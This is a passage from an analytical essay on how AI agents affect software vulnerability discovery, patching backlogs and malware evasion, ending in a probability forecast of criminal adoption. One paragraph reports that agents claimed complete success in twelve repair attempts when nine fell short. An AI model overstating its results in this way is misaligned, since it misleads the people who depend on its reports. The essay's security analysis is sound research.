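Neither the shorter median nor the OpenEMR attacks can show that AI wrote the exploits. Criminals attacked some flaws within hours long before they had agents. The number of flaws exploited within a month has also stayed flat, so the shorter median seems to come mainly from flaws that attackers used to take longer to exploit. There is good evidence that agents can write exploits, but only weak evidence so far that they have changed which methods most criminals choose. The AI-run campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 used off-the-shelf hacking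 tools, so it doesn't settle whether they have.

### Defenders find flaws faster than they can fix them

Defenders also have agents, and sometimes get them first. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Mythos to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, says the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. It adds that progress was limited by the speed of verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and no longer by the speed of finding them.

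The open-source part of this work is the best public measurement of the problem. The table compares the figures for 22 May recorded by Openwall (2026) with those for 2 November on Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

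The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled to one in eight, but the backlog tripled. That share is still far below the half that defenders would need in the extended Garfinkel and Dafoe model. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the reports were recent and patches take time. It also leaves out about 38,000 candidate flaws that the AI models had flagged by November, most of which nobody outside Anthropic had yet reviewed.

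VulnCheck's critique, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts even fewer fixes, only 217, using the dashboard's list of individual entries. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares this critique with Anthropic's figures and finds it partly justified and partly based on a misreading. Outsiders can measure only the open-source work, which excludes fixes that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products.

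Companies with paid staff do seem able to fix far more. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update for July covered 622 flaws, up from the previous record of 206, set in June. Others are trying to bring similar resources to open-source software. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes one such effort.

For many volunteer developers, checking reports is harder than writing patches. Stenberg says assessing a report to curl takes hours to days, while fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick. By VulnCheck's count, curl had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. It rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity.

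This can be reconciled with the dashboard, where outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. The firms count any real flaw, including one that developers don't consider worth fixing, and Anthropic sends some reports without this review. The number of patches is a better measure of usefulness, as Anthropic itself says.

The same problem limited retraining against evasive DGAs, where computing was inexpensive but checking alarms took a lot of work. Defenders would gain a great deal if agents could check alarms reliably. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This spares the developers most of the work, although somebody still has to pay for the filtering.

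Some evidence suggests that both sides' tools find the same flaws, which would help defenders. VulnCheck counted two duplicates among Anthropic's findings in September and 1,670 in November. Stenberg also says that duplicates have become common because several people run the same tools. However, Anthropic updates its list in large batches, so the jump may partly reflect the timing of updates. A duplicate helps defenders only if somebody fixes the flaw. Until then, the duplicate is a sign that an attacker with a similar tool could find the flaw too.

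Agents are less reliable at repair than one would expect from their scores on published flaws. In the five environments without published solutions, Heldt and colleagues found that repair scores were higher than attack scores in two and lower in three. No system earned any credit for repair in two of the five. Agents reported complete success in twelve repair attempts, but nine of those attempts received less than full marks.

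Heldt and colleagues also let an attacking agent respond to the defender's changes, and the attacker won 115 of 117 rounds. This is less damning than it sounds, because the attacker could read each patch and also won the round if the patch broke the program. The rounds also continued from one another, so they aren't 117 independent tests. In a separate set of 524 tests where the patch stopped the original exploit, another exploit succeeded in 92, or about 18%. A defender who checks a patch only against the known attack will therefore often miss another that still works. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of another study of AI-written patches, which, judging by the title, found a similarly poor result.

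Contests in which agents attacked and defended computer systems gave a more favourable result for defenders. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 such contests, in which defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws and attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to rule out a real advantage for either side.

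The most valuable defensive agent against DGAs could reverse-engineer new malware and recover its algorithm and seed, which would make a classifier unnecessary. We can't infer how well agents would do this from their success at repairing software.

### A worked forecast

Suppose researchers publish a new technique at the end of 2026 in which an AI agent adapts malware to evade a particular kind of learned detector. How likely is it that someone will document criminals using it by the end of 2027?

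Exploits for software flaws can supply a base rate for how often attackers adopt demonstrated techniques. VulnCheck found exploits for 10,480 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. In 2025 it also added 884 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited, and 47.7% of them, or about 422, had 2025 CVE numbers. Dividing 422 by 10,480 gives about 4%.

The 4% figure is only a rough guide. It may be too high, because some of the 422 may never have had a public exploit, or too low, because many of the exploits were AI-generated code that didn't work. The DGA episode gives a similar figure. Researchers published four evasive generators between 2016 and 2019, and no known malware has used them. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a fifth generator a one in six chance of adoption. That is about 2.6% a year when spread over the seven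 years since 2019.

The next step is to adjust for what agents change, which is easiest with odds. A probability of 4% is odds of 1 to 24. Suppose lower costs triple the odds of adoption, and better detection then doubles them because simpler methods stop working. The odds become 6 to 24, a probability of 20%.

Both multipliers are guesses. The slow growth in exploited flaws in 2026 suggests that lower costs have had little effect so far, which would mean a multiplier close to 1. An attacker who needs many different versions of a program might benefit much more. Better detection could reduce adoption if the new detectors also catch the new technique, or if attackers avoid them in other ways, as operators of registered DGAs did. The table changes one assumption at a time.

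| Assumption | Low value | Forecast | High value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (4%) | 1.4% | 8% | 8% | 34% |
| Multiplier for lower cost (3) | 1 | 8% | 10 | 45% |
| Multiplier for better detection (2) | 0.5 | 6% | 5 | 38% |
| All three at once | | 0.7% | | 81% |

The low base rate is Garrity's ratio of newly exploited flaws to all newly published ones, most of which had no demonstrated attack. The high one assumes that only half of the 10,480 flaws had a working exploit. The resulting range, from under 1% to 81%, is too wide to predict whether attackers will adopt the technique. The result depends most on the guess about cost, which is also what DGAs are least useful for estimating.

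The forecast covers only documented use, and skilled evasion is easier to miss than an exploit that breaks into a server. If defenders were only half as likely to notice it, the 20% forecast would fall to about 10% with no change in what criminals did.

New evidence could change each part of the estimate. If analysts found malware that used one of the four published generators, the rule of succession would give 5.6% a year instead of 2.6%. The multiplier for cost should go up if the number of exploited flaws started to grow as fast as the number of published ones, or if rare techniques made up 10% of AI-assisted attacks instead of under 2.5%. The multiplier should fall towards 1 if the number of exploited flaws and the share of rare techniques both stayed flat through 2027 while criminals had access to models as capable as Mythos.

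For detection, the most useful evidence would be how attackers react when a large email or antivirus provider blocks a simple trick. The multiplier should rise if they develop evasion for that detector, and fall below 1 if they switch to stolen passwords or another route. The share of reported flaws that developers fix wouldn't affect this forecast much, but it would affect how much harm attackers could do with other methods. A rise in that share from one in eight to more than half would be good evidence that defenders had begun to benefit from better searching for flaws.
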